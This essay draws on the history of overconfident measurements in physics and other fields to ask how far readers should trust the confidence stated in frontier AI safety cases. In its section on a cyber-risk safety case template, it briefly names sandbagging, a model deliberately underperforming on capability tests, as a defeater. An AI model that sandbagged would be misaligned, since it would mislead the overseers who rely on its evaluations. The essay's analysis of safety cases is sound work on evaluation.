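# What the record of overconfident scientific measurements implies for AI safety cases

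## What stated confidence means, and how a safety case uses it

When scientists report a measurement, they usually give two numbers, the value and an estimate of how far wrong it may be. Overconfidence means stating intervals that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, for one's actual rate of error. Researchers have found it in measurements of physical constants, experts' estimates and engineers' forecasts of accidents, though not in every case they studied. Similar statements of confidence now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, have written safety cases, which come from older industries, into their safety policies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its readers have to decide how much to believe it, and the history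 of scientific error is one of the few bodies of data relevant to that decision.

### Intervals, coverage and calibration

The number after the ± sign is the standard uncertainty, the stated size of a typical error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide published by JCGM, a joint committee of the world's main measurement and standards bodies, defines it as a standard deviation. If errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the estimate about 68% of the time. It lies within two 95.45% of the time and within three 99.73% of the time, according to NIST, the US national measurement institute. An exact 95% interval extends 1.96 standard uncertainties each way, and a 98% interval extends 2.33. So a rod with a reported length of 100 ± 2 millimetres has a 68% interval from 98 to 102, a 95% interval from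 about 96.1 to 103.9, and a 98% interval from about 95.3 to 104.7.

Those percentages are claims about frequency. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. The Particle Data Group (2026), a collaboration that compiles the properties of subatomic particles, explains the idea by imagining that physicists repeat one experiment many times. The interval would vary from run to run, and a proper 95% interval would contain the fixed true value in 95% of the runs. A single interval can't show whether the stated 95% was right, so checking it requires many intervals whose true values later became known.

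Calibration applies the same test to probabilities. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things prove true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the example of a person who assigns many statements a probability of 0.8. The person is well calibrated if 80% of them are true, overconfident if only 70% are, and underconfident if 95% are. For quantities, experimenters often ask for two values, one that the truth has a 1% chance of falling below and one that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The surprise index is the percentage of these 98% intervals that miss the true value. Ideally it is 2%. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it was typically 20 to 50%, although some groups of weather forecasters did very well on similar tasks.

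### Errors that more data do not remove

Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next, and averaging reduces it. If single readings scatter with standard deviation s, the mean of n readings has a standard uncertainty of s/√n, so the mean of a hundred readings is ten times as precise as a single reading. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way, so averaging does not reduce it. If a scale reads five grams heavy, the average of a thousand weighings of a letter will be very precise but still five grams too high.

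Experimenters can correct for a systematic effect that they recognise, and they then add the uncertainty of the correction to the total. According to JCGM, an unrecognised systematic effect also adds to the error of a result, but the evaluation of uncertainty cannot take it into account. Measures of uncertainty also do not allow for blunders in recording or analysing data. A standard uncertainty worked out strictly by the rules therefore gives the size of a typical error, provided that the experimenters overlooked nothing important.

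Even careful laboratories can miss errors. Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants*, describe an experiment on the recoil of rubidium atoms that helps determine one of the basic constants of physics. In 2011 the experimenters reported a result with a standard uncertainty of 1.2 parts in a billion. An improved version, reported in 2020, uncovered "previously unrecognized systematic effects" in the earlier experiment. The new value was lower by about three parts in a billion, or roughly two and a half times the uncertainty stated in 2011.

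A published error bar in physics may also include someone's judgement. The JCGM guide distinguishes uncertainties estimated from the scatter of repeated observations (Type A) from those based on any other information, such as a handbook value or long experience with an instrument (Type B). A Type B figure expresses a degree of belief. The guide treats both types as standard deviations and combines them into one total.

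### The electron mass: one miss worked through

To compare errors across quantities with different units, analysts use the normalised error, the distance between an estimate and the true or later value divided by the stated standard uncertainty. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, illustrated it with the mass of the electron. The recommended value in 1961 was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV/c², a unit of mass common in particle physics. By 1990 the value was 0.51099906, with an uncertainty almost fifty times smaller, which makes it a good stand-in for the truth. The normalised error of the old value is then

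(0.51099906 − 0.510976) / 0.000007 = 0.00002306 / 0.000007 ≈ 3.3.

If errors are normally distributed, an error of at least 3.3 standard uncertainties in either direction should happen about once in a thousand measurements. The 95% interval around the 1961 value had an upper limit of 0.510990 and the 98% interval had an upper limit of 0.510992, both well below the later value.

The 1961 figure is still 3.3 standard uncertainties too low when compared with the 2022 value in the Particle Data Group's *e MASS*, a listing of successive recommendations. The 1973 recommendation had a stated uncertainty five times smaller, and it was too high by 3.2 of its own standard uncertainties. Between 2018 and 2022 the recommended mass rose by 4.6 times the 2018 uncertainty. This change is harder to interpret, because the 2022 value is no more precise than the 2018 value and so cannot serve as the truth.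 Shlyakhter included a pair of values in his analysis only if the later uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the earlier one.

A single constant chosen because it makes a good example proves little, since among a thousand well-measured quantities there should be about one miss of this size. Only an audit of many constants can show whether such misses are more common than the error bars allow. There is some reason to expect that they are. The usual justification for the normal curve is a theorem about sums of many random errors, and Shlyakhter points out that it does not apply where systematic errors make up much of the uncertainty. The curve may still describe small errors fairly well but greatly underestimate how often large ones occur, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. A 68% interval could then be roughly right while a 98% interval from the same data was badly wrong.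 One remedy is to multiply the stated uncertainty by a number called an inflation factor, to allow for errors nobody suspected.

### What a safety case contains

British regulators formally introduced the safety case for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries where failures kill people have since adopted it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot behind a company's own interface therefore does not cover the same model once anyone can download it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, also requires the conclusion to be about outcomes. A developer has to show that the system is safe enough,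 and it is not sufficient to show that it met a standard or went through good tests.

The top-level claim of a safety case is the conclusion that the whole argument is meant to support. The writer breaks this claim into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to bear on it directly. Defeaters are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument, and a good case lists them.

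*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this might work for cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is split into two subclaims, one for conventional attacks and one for new kinds of attack. For conventional attacks, the developer lists ways the model could do harm. For example, it might help a technical non-expert match a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker up, at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators can't test this on a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters. If the model, or a novice working with it, scores below the apprentice's level, that is evidence for the subclaim about conventional attacks.

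The result counts only if the puzzles resemble the real task, the apprentice's level is about right, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. The defeaters are reasons to doubt these claims. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that the model does badly on. A hostile state may have private data it could use to train the model further. The model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). No one can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model. It includes the caveat that harm could come faster than the response.

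This is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. If the model passes the tests, the developer has to argue something else, for instance that safeguards prevent misuse. Feakins and colleagues object that such templates concentrate on release, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the first design decisions to the end of a system's life. They also fault this template for placing evidence directly under the claim about new attacks, with no argument to connect the two.

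### Where confidence enters the case

Stated confidence applies most obviously to measured results. AI systems are too opaque for analytic proof, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), so evidence about a model has to come from watching what it does. Suppose a model solves 6 of 50 puzzles, a rate of 12%, and the apprentice's level is 30%. The standard uncertainty from the limited number of puzzles is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50), or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 21%. Using 200 puzzles would halve that uncertainty. But if the evaluators used clumsy instructions or gave the model poor tools, every score is too low, and more puzzles of the same sort will not reveal the problem. Such poor elicitation of a model's abilities is what physicists call a systematic error.

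Safety cases can use experts' probabilities where measurements are missing or insufficient. Goemans and colleagues would let experts estimate how well an attacker of a given grade would do on the puzzles, alongside or in place of an experiment with real people. A structured procedure for obtaining such probabilities or intervals is called expert elicitation.

The next step is to infer the claim from the evidence, and a low score on puzzles does not by itself show that a novice with the model could not harm a power grid. The template assumes some of the links it needs without evidence, for example that it has identified every important way in which a test can understate a model's abilities. Its claims are also binary, so a claim counts as simply true once substantiated. The template's designers acknowledge that real developers would hold such claims with varying confidence, and they suggest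 attaching probabilities to them. There are several competing methods for doing this.

Last, someone has to compare the estimated risk with a risk threshold, a level above which a developer or regulator requires action. Goemans and colleagues state theirs in words ("unacceptable") because they judge that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. A numerical threshold lets the developer leave a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimate and the threshold that allows for error in the estimate. If the threshold is stated only in words, whoever applies it has to allow for error when judging what "unacceptable" means.

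### Doubt about a quantity and doubt about a claim

A developer might say it is 95% confident that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million. If true values fell outside the intervals scientists reported in the past more often than the scientists allowed for, how much less than 95% confident should a reader be?

The developer's sentence contains two probabilities. "One in a million" describes the system, and "95%" describes the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference using a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have failed one time in twenty, we can be 95% confident in this forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasoning behind it, even if the forecast is itself a probability. A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence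 in it. "No cyber risk at all" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, while a claim that serious harm has at most some stated probability is weaker and easier to support.

The record of past measurements bears most directly on quantities, such as the model's puzzle score. If evaluators' errors are larger than they suppose, one can widen the score's standard uncertainty. The score of 12% is 18 points below the apprentice's 30%, or 3.9 standard uncertainties, and on the normal curve the chance of so large an error in the dangerous direction is about 1 in 22,000. Doubling the standard uncertainty reduces the gap to just under 2 standard uncertainties and raises the chance to about 1 in 40, an increase of more than five-hundredfold. The same change in uncertainty would hardly matter for a middling probability.

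A claim such as "we have identified every serious way in which the model could help an attacker" is either true or false, so it has no interval to widen. The relevant record is a hit rate, meaning how often comparable people have been right about statements they held with 95% confidence. Errors in physical constants bear on the claim only indirectly, as evidence that capable people overlook things. Some claims can take either form. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who reviewed the two kinds of judgement separately, note that one can always reword a question about the population of Brazil as a statement that it exceeds 85 million. "The model scores below the apprentice" can likewise be turned back into a question about a quantity, but a claim that a list is complete cannot.

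Barrett and colleagues' forecaster can also look up many earlier forecasts of the same kind. A developer with a handful of safety cases, each for a new model, has no such record and has to use one from other people working on other problems. Shlyakhter faced the same difficulty in assessing environmental risks, and advised choosing the past data that most closely resemble the current problem. He expected the correction to be small where the main source of variation is well understood. He acknowledged that data on old misunderstandings cannot prevent a new one in a significantly different situation, and claimed only that they help in deciding how much to allow for error.

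## Physical constants that moved outside their error bars

Physical constants are among the easiest quantities on which to check scientists' stated uncertainties, because they do not change and physicists keep measuring them with better instruments. One can compare an error bar from the 1930s with a value that is now far more precise. The record also includes recommended values, which come from what physicists call adjustments, a practice the American physicist Raymond Birge began in 1929. In an adjustment, reviewers gather the best measurements available at one time and work out a consistent set of constants from them (Grégis, 2019, *Assessing accuracy in measurement*). CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, has issued such sets since 1973. One might expect the reviewers' error bars to be more reliable than those of any single laboratory, because reviewers can compare many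 experiments.

### The audit of 1986

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012), first published in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1986, is the best-known check of these histories. It covers measurements of several constants, including the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, as well as estimates of the properties of subatomic particles and the values recommended by successive reviewers. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that a new result counts as a surprise if it differs from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old result's stated uncertainty, and that the ideal surprise rate is again 2%.

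The actual rates were higher. According to a summary of the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were surprises, or about 21 where there should have been six. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the surprise index ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, describing the same paper, give a range of about 10 to 40%. On either account the physicists were overconfident, though generally less so than the people in the psychological studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed.

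Some of these sets are too small to prove much. In a set of 14, one miss gives a surprise index of 7%, and even if all 14 of the 98% intervals are sound, there will be at least one miss about a quarter of the time. But a rate of 57% would mean eight misses even in the smallest set, far too many to be chance if the errors were independent. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the summary, adds that far fewer than half of the values fell inside the middle 50% intervals, so the problem was not limited to rare large errors. One reader suggested that journals might prefer aberrant results, which would make correctly computed intervals look too narrow in print. Hanson replied that almost all studies in this kind of physics get published.

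### The speed of light

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes one of these histories in detail, that of the speed of light. In 1929 Albert Michelson began a measurement near Laguna Beach, California. His method sends light from a rotating mirror to a fixed mirror and back. By the time the light returns, the rotating mirror has turned slightly, and the shift in the image gives the speed. Michelson died early in the work. His collaborators Pease and Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years and published a value of 299,774 km/s in 1935. Anderson and Hüttel then used a different method, sending pulsing light down two paths of different lengths and comparing the phases of the two beams electrically. Their results were within 3 km/s of the Californian value. Birge reviewed the evidence in 1942 and, impressed by the agreement between methods, recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s.

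The speed of light is exactly 299,792.458 km/s. The international definition of the metre fixed this value in 1983, based on a 1972 measurement with an uncertainty of about one metre per second (Beauchemin and Staley, *Uncertainty*, 2026). The table gives the normalised error of each result against this value. The 1876 figure comes from Beauchemin and Staley and the rest from Isaac.

| Result | Value (km/s) | Normalised error |
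|---|---|---|
| Cornu, 1876 | 300,400 ± 300 | 2.0 (too high) |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 (too low) |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 (too low) |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 (too low) |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 (too low) |
| Birge's recommendation, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 (too low) |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 (too high) |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 (too high) |
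| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 (too high) |

Of the measurements before 1942, only the 1935 result is badly wrong by its own error bar, but all four from 1935 to 1941 are too low. The average of those four, weighted by their stated precision, is 299,773.3 ± 4.6, which is 4.2 standard uncertainties below the true value. The formula for the average assumes that the errors are independent and partly cancel. These errors were all in the same direction, so combining the results reduced the stated uncertainty but not the error.

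Birge also supplied the ±6 km/s error bar on the 1935 result. The original paper gave an average deviation of 11 km/s. The readings had a sharp peak and long tails, and Birge split them into a "good" group and a "bad" group and took the ±6 from the good one. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, and using that as the standard uncertainty reduces the normalised error from 3.1 to 1.4. But the textbook formula for the uncertainty in the mean of 3,000 such readings gives only 0.24 km/s, so even ±6 was a large allowance for systematic error, and it was still too small.

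Engineers noticed the problem with the official speed of light before most physicists did. During the Second World War, the British radar system Oboe guided bombers by timing signals between the aircraft and two ground stations. Distances calculated with the official value were slightly wrong, and the engineers removed most of the discrepancy by using 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he compared distances from Shoran, an American radar system, with ground surveys. After checking the equipment and the calculations, he worked backwards from the surveyed distances and got 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair's correction in a separate Army Map Service analysis implied 299,792.3 km/s.

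Reviewers took a little longer to accept the change. In 1951 Bearden and Watts recommended a value between the older and newer groups. They also raised the uncertainty of Bergstrand's latest result from 0.25 to 2 km/s, to cover systematic errors he had not calculated. His result was wrong by 0.24 km/s, so the original error bar had been about right and the eightfold increase was unnecessary.

### The electron's charge and CP violation

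Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air, with and without an electric field. According to Henrion and Fischhoff, his value was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air.

Measuring more drops would not have corrected Millikan's error, because he used the same value for the viscosity of air in every calculation. A drop falls at a steady speed v when its weight equals the drag of the air, which is 6πηrv for a drop of radius r in air of viscosity η. The weight is proportional to r³, so the radius calculated from the speed is proportional to √η. The charge is calculated from the drag on the drop while the field acts on it. That drag is proportional to ηr, so the calculated charge is proportional to η^(3/2). A viscosity 0.4% too low therefore makes every calculated charge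 0.6% too low. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity would have confirmed Millikan's result. Physicists eventually got a better value for the charge by a separate method, X-ray diffraction.

CP violation is a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and that of mirror-image antimatter. One measure of it, η₊₋, compares how readily the long-lived and short-lived forms of a particle called the neutral kaon decay into two charged pions. Henrion and Fischhoff report that measurements after 1973 lay about seven standard deviations from the average of the earlier experiments. Isaac, citing the historian of physics Allan Franklin, puts the gap at eight. If errors followed the normal curve, one of at least seven standard deviations would occur about three times in a trillion. A shared error in the earlier experiments, or influence among the experimenters, is a much more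 likely explanation than chance.

### Why laboratories agree too well, or not at all

An unsuspected systematic error more easily explains a wrong answer from one laboratory than the same wrong answer from several laboratories with different equipment. Birge returned to the speed of light in 1957 and considered eight results that six investigators had obtained by four methods. On average, they agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. He thought that an experimenter with new apparatus usually starts with results far from the accepted value, looks for the faults that cause this, and stops when the result is close to the accepted value.

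This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the accepted value is 16 km/s too low, and a new apparatus has two faults, one that adds 30 km/s to the result and one that subtracts 16. The first result is 30 km/s above the accepted value, so the experimenter searches for a fault, finds the larger one and rightly corrects it. The new result matches the accepted value, so the experimenter makes the mistake of ending the search and leaves the second fault in place. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias recalled that Richard Feynman blamed a similar process for the history of measurements of the electron's charge after Millikan. Feynman seemed to believe that physicists had since learned better, but the reader doubted it.

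One remedy is blind analysis, in which experimenters work on data that someone has shifted by a secret amount, so they can't tell whether their result agrees with earlier ones. Isaac describes how a team at Fermilab, an American particle laboratory, did this when measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further secret shift. The team removed the clock's shift only after the groups had compared their results and decided to publish. Isaac also argues that high precision helps expose a false consensus. Aslakson and Bergstrand persuaded others largely because their readings were consistent, but Birge had trusted the 1935 measurement for much the same reason.

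In *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants* (1961), Youden, a statistical consultant to the US National Bureau of Standards, complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of either one's estimated error. He wrote that the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory". His examples include a measurement of gravity that used two measuring rules, with 32 drops for each. Single drops scattered by 0.6 milligals with one rule and 0.9 with the other (a milligal is about a millionth of the Earth's gravity). The averages differed by 1.5 milligals, nearly eight times the standard uncertainty of the difference implied by this scatter.

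To explain such gaps, Youden imagined an apparatus with ten small errors of one unit each, equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs, 112 give a total error of at least six units, so about one laboratory in nine would be wrong by at least six times the uncertainty of a single component. But a laboratory that combined all ten errors by the usual rule would state an uncertainty of √10, or 3.2 units, and a total error of six units would be an unremarkable 1.9 times that. Youden's argument applies to laboratories that report only the scatter of their readings. It does not explain the speed of light discrepancy, because the error bar there already included an allowance for systematic error.

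Youden thought that laboratories reported small errors partly to show that they worked precisely and partly in the hope that others would give their results more weight. The usual averaging method weights each result by the inverse square of its reported uncertainty, so halving the error bar quadruples the result's weight. Youden preferred to judge uncertainty from the differences between laboratories, but this works poorly with only two results. If both deserve equal trust and their errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval has to be 13 times as wide as the gap between them. With a third independent result, an interval three times as wide as the full range of results is enough.

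### Recommended values from 1973 to the present

*The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Cohen and Taylor, 1987) lists how much eight constants changed between the 1973 and 1986 recommended values. E. Richard Cohen and Barry Taylor had also carried out the 1973 adjustment for CODATA. The middle column of the table divides each change by the uncertainty stated in 1973. The last column divides the difference between the 1986 value and the 2022 value in NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants* by the uncertainty stated in 1986.

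| Constant | 1973 value against 1986 | 1986 value against 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Electron charge | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Planck constant | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Electron mass | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Avogadro constant | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Proton–electron mass ratio | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Faraday constant | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Josephson frequency–voltage ratio | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Six of the eight constants moved outside the 98% intervals given for them in 1973. These shifts were not independent, because all six constants depend on the factor that relates the volt as laboratories maintained it to the official volt, and this factor fell by 7.8 parts per million. Cohen and Taylor trace the change to their decision in 1973 to leave out two measurements of the Faraday constant (the charge carried by a mole of electrons) that seemed to conflict with the other data. They write that "in retrospect,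 the disagreement was comparatively mild." The large changes would not have happened if they had kept the two measurements.

In 1986 they again deleted data, cutting 38 items to 22. This time they argued that the rejected measurements either could not be right or were too imprecise to matter, and they predicted that changes as large as those since 1973 were unlikely to recur. Four years later Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, examined new results with uncertainties five to seven times smaller and found that the values had changed by less than twice their 1986 uncertainties. The 1986 uncertainties also held up over a much longer period, since none of the eight errors in the last column of the table falls outside a 95% interval. The same two reviewers, using similar methods, had produced one set of error bars that was much too narrow and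 another that was about right.

In the newest revision, the Bohr radius, which sets the size of a hydrogen atom, fell by 4.5 times its earlier standard uncertainty. It was 0.529177210903 ångströms in the table of Particle Data Group (2023), with an uncertainty of 80 in the last two digits, and is 0.529177210544 in the group's 2026 table. Six other constants on the same page moved by between 4.3 and 4.6 times their earlier uncertainties. All seven, and the electron mass, depend on the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, so someone counting surprises could count one revision as seven or eight. As with the electron mass, the new values are no more precise than the old ones, so they cannot be treated as the true values.

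The gravitational constant, G, is a different problem because its measurements openly disagree. In the 1998 adjustment, CODATA raised the uncertainty of G to about twelve times the 1986 figure, mainly because of one strongly discrepant result. For the latest adjustment, Mohr and colleagues report, the committee used 16 measurements and multiplied the stated uncertainty of each by 3.9, the factor needed to bring every measurement within two of its enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. The worst measurement was therefore nearly eight of its stated uncertainties away. The recommended value is now 6.67430 ± 0.00015 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). The 1986 value, 6.67259 ± 0.00085, is lower by 2.0 of its own standard uncertainties, just outside the 95% interval but inside the 98% one.

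This procedure depends on visible disagreement. In 1941 it would not have enlarged the error bars on the speed of light, because the four results lay within 5 km/s of each other. Reviewers could instead have added an allowance for errors that nobody had yet thought of. But Isaac notes approvingly that the international guide to measurement uncertainty does not favour large arbitrary additions. The guide calls for a justification of each contribution to the total. In the Overcoming Bias discussion, Perry Metzger objected to widening all error bars because different laboratories make different systematic errors, and probably only some of them understate theirs. Error bars that are too wide also hide where the good experiments cluster, and this mistake is harder to notice because few results fall outside such bars. Hanson replied that the difficulty of measurement explains error but not a persistent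 bias in one direction, which physicists could correct once they had seen the record.

### How much the histories can prove

Writers tend to retell the speed of light and Millikan's oil drops because the errors were large and the stories are good. These cases show how a false consensus can form, but not how often one does. The 306 particle estimates are a better guide to the frequency because they are by far the largest set in the 1986 audit. Their 7% surprise rate is at the low end of the audit's range. The compilers of particle data publish plots of how their values have changed and describe most of them as a "dull progression" toward greater precision. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) disputes this description and points to six quantities that moved outside their original error bars. But the bars are 68% intervals, so about a third of them should miss the true value even if the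 stated uncertainties are sound.

The scoring can also exaggerate overconfidence, because it compares the change in a value with the old uncertainty alone, treating the later value as the truth. If the later measurement is independent but only as precise as the earlier one, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either uncertainty. Changes of more than 2.33 old uncertainties will then occur 10% of the time, rather than 2%, even if both laboratories are perfectly calibrated. Shlyakhter's rule that the later uncertainty be at least four times smaller brings the expected rate down to 2.4%. This effect doesn't explain the misses on the speed of light and on the 1973 constants, because the later values are far more precise. It could inflate a surprise index of 7 or 10% unless the comparison values were much more precise than the old ones.

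Shared errors bias the count the other way. In 1942, anyone who checked the earlier measurements against Birge's recommended value would have found a normalised error of 0.3 for the 1935 result and zero for Anderson's 1941 result, and concluded that the error bars were too wide. Successive adjustments also reuse some of the same data, which makes an old value look better than it would against entirely new experiments. Collecting more stories about famous constants fixes neither problem. A fairer sample would include every quantity of a given kind that several laboratories have measured, whether or not anything interesting happened to it. Bailey (2016) took a similarly broad approach in *Not Normal*, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, and still found large disagreements far more often than a normal distribution predicts.

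## How often repeated measurements disagree

Studies that pool many quantities avoid the bias towards famous failures. Some compare an old value with a later, far more precise one, which shows roughly how far the old value was from the truth. Others compare every pair of measurements of a quantity, which uses more data but shows only whether the measurements agree.

### Old values checked against better ones

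Shlyakhter calculated normalised errors for collections of physics data by pairing the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent. This gave him 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of excited atomic nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei deflect slow neutrons. In these collections, 15 to 30% of errors exceeded two standard uncertainties, compared with about 5% in a normal distribution. About 5% exceeded four standard uncertainties, which is about 17 errors in 340 pairs, compared with 0.02 expected from a normal distribution.

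Shlyakhter kept only pairs in which the later uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the earlier one and the normalised error was below ten. He excluded larger errors because they suggested a major mistake in the old measurement. Excluding them makes the record look better than it was, though the results hardly changed when he varied either cut-off. A companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of routine scientific data are gross errors, and someone who relies on a new measurement can't know whether it is one of them. But physicists usually have the least experience with a quantity when they first measure it, so pairing the earliest value with the latest may exaggerate the errors in more mature work. Normalised errors don't always shrink with experience, however. Those for the neutron's lifetime did not, even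 though successive measurements came closer to the truth over the years.

Laboratories rarely measure the same environmental sample twice, but lawyers requested repeat measurements of soil around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, to establish whether the data would stand up in litigation. Shlyakhter obtained about 200 pairs of readings for three uranium isotopes, and the errors were distributed much like those in nuclear physics. This comparison is looser because the new readings may have been no more precise than the old ones. If so, even with sound uncertainties, 16% of the differences would exceed two old standard uncertainties. Only 0.5% would exceed four, however, so the long tail is harder to explain this way.

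Projections did much worse. In the early 1970s the United Nations published low, medium and high projections of the 1985 population of 164 countries. Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval and compared it with the later figures. He did the same for projections of American energy production and use in 1990, which the *Annual Energy Outlook* had made three, five and seven years ahead. The curves he fitted to the two sets imply that about a quarter of the errors exceeded four standard uncertainties. The energy projections made three years ahead were somewhat more accurate than those made seven years ahead, but their ranges were also narrower, so they missed by many standard uncertainties about as often.

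These figures leave out the worst cases. Shlyakhter excluded 31 of the 164 countries in one account and 50 in the other, some because of unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. Of 544 energy projections, he dropped 144 (26%) because they missed by more than a hundred times the stated uncertainty. Errors that large suggest that the published ranges were not meant as intervals for the outcome. Forecasters produced them by varying a few model inputs, such as economic growth, so the ranges could not account for errors in the model. The projections are therefore weaker evidence that forecasters misjudged their own uncertainty than the physics data are that physicists did. They still show that a reader who treated such a range as an interval for the outcome would have been overconfident.

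### Measurements compared in pairs

Bailey needed no true value, because he compared measurements with each other. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

For example, the measurements 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, and their combined uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5, so z = 2. If the stated uncertainties are correct and the errors are independent and normal, z exceeds 2 in 4.6% of pairs.

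Bailey included a quantity only if it had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Ten measurements of one quantity make 45 pairs, so he gave each pair a weight of 10/45 to keep the most-measured quantities from dominating the results. He kept results that researchers later withdrew or corrected, because they were the best available at the time. The particle and nuclear data came from standard compilations, and the medical data from reviews of clinical trials by the Cochrane collaboration. The remaining data came from comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or a divided archaeological sample.

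The table gives the shares of pairs that differ by more than two and by more than five combined standard uncertainties, and the distance within which 95% of the differences lie. The last column describes the shape of the distribution, and low numbers mean heavy tails.

| Field | Measurements | Beyond 2 | Beyond 5 | 95% lie within | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
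| – national standards only | 3,712 | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| – stable particles only | 3,041 | 9.1% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Fundamental constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Normal distribution | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | unlimited |

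Measurements of the fundamental constants disagreed more than those in nuclear or particle physics in general, even though physicists care more about the constants. But this set covers only seven constants, and 89 of its 320 measurements are of the gravitational constant, which are notoriously inconsistent. Excluding those 89 raises the degrees of freedom from 1.8 to 3.2, about the same as for medicine.

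Medical trials disagree about as often as physics experiments, relative to their stated uncertainties. Some of that disagreement is probably real variation rather than error, because two trials of a drug never study quite the same patients. The largest inconsistency in Bailey's medical data concerns fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine. The trials differed in their populations and in how they defined and reported minor side effects, so each result may have been accurate for what that trial measured.

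### What two or three degrees of freedom mean

Bailey tried many curves on these distributions, and by far the best fit was the Student-t distribution. In this curve the frequency of a disagreement of size z is proportional to

[1 + z²/(νσ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2).

The parameter σ sets the width of the central part, and ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. As ν grows, the curve approaches the normal distribution. At ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of a thousand values is no more reliable than a single value.

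Statisticians normally see this curve in small samples, where an uncertainty estimated from n readings is sometimes far too small by chance. Errors divided by the estimated uncertainty then follow a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With two or three degrees of freedom, the published uncertainties were therefore about as reliable as if each came from three or four readings, although most were based on far more.

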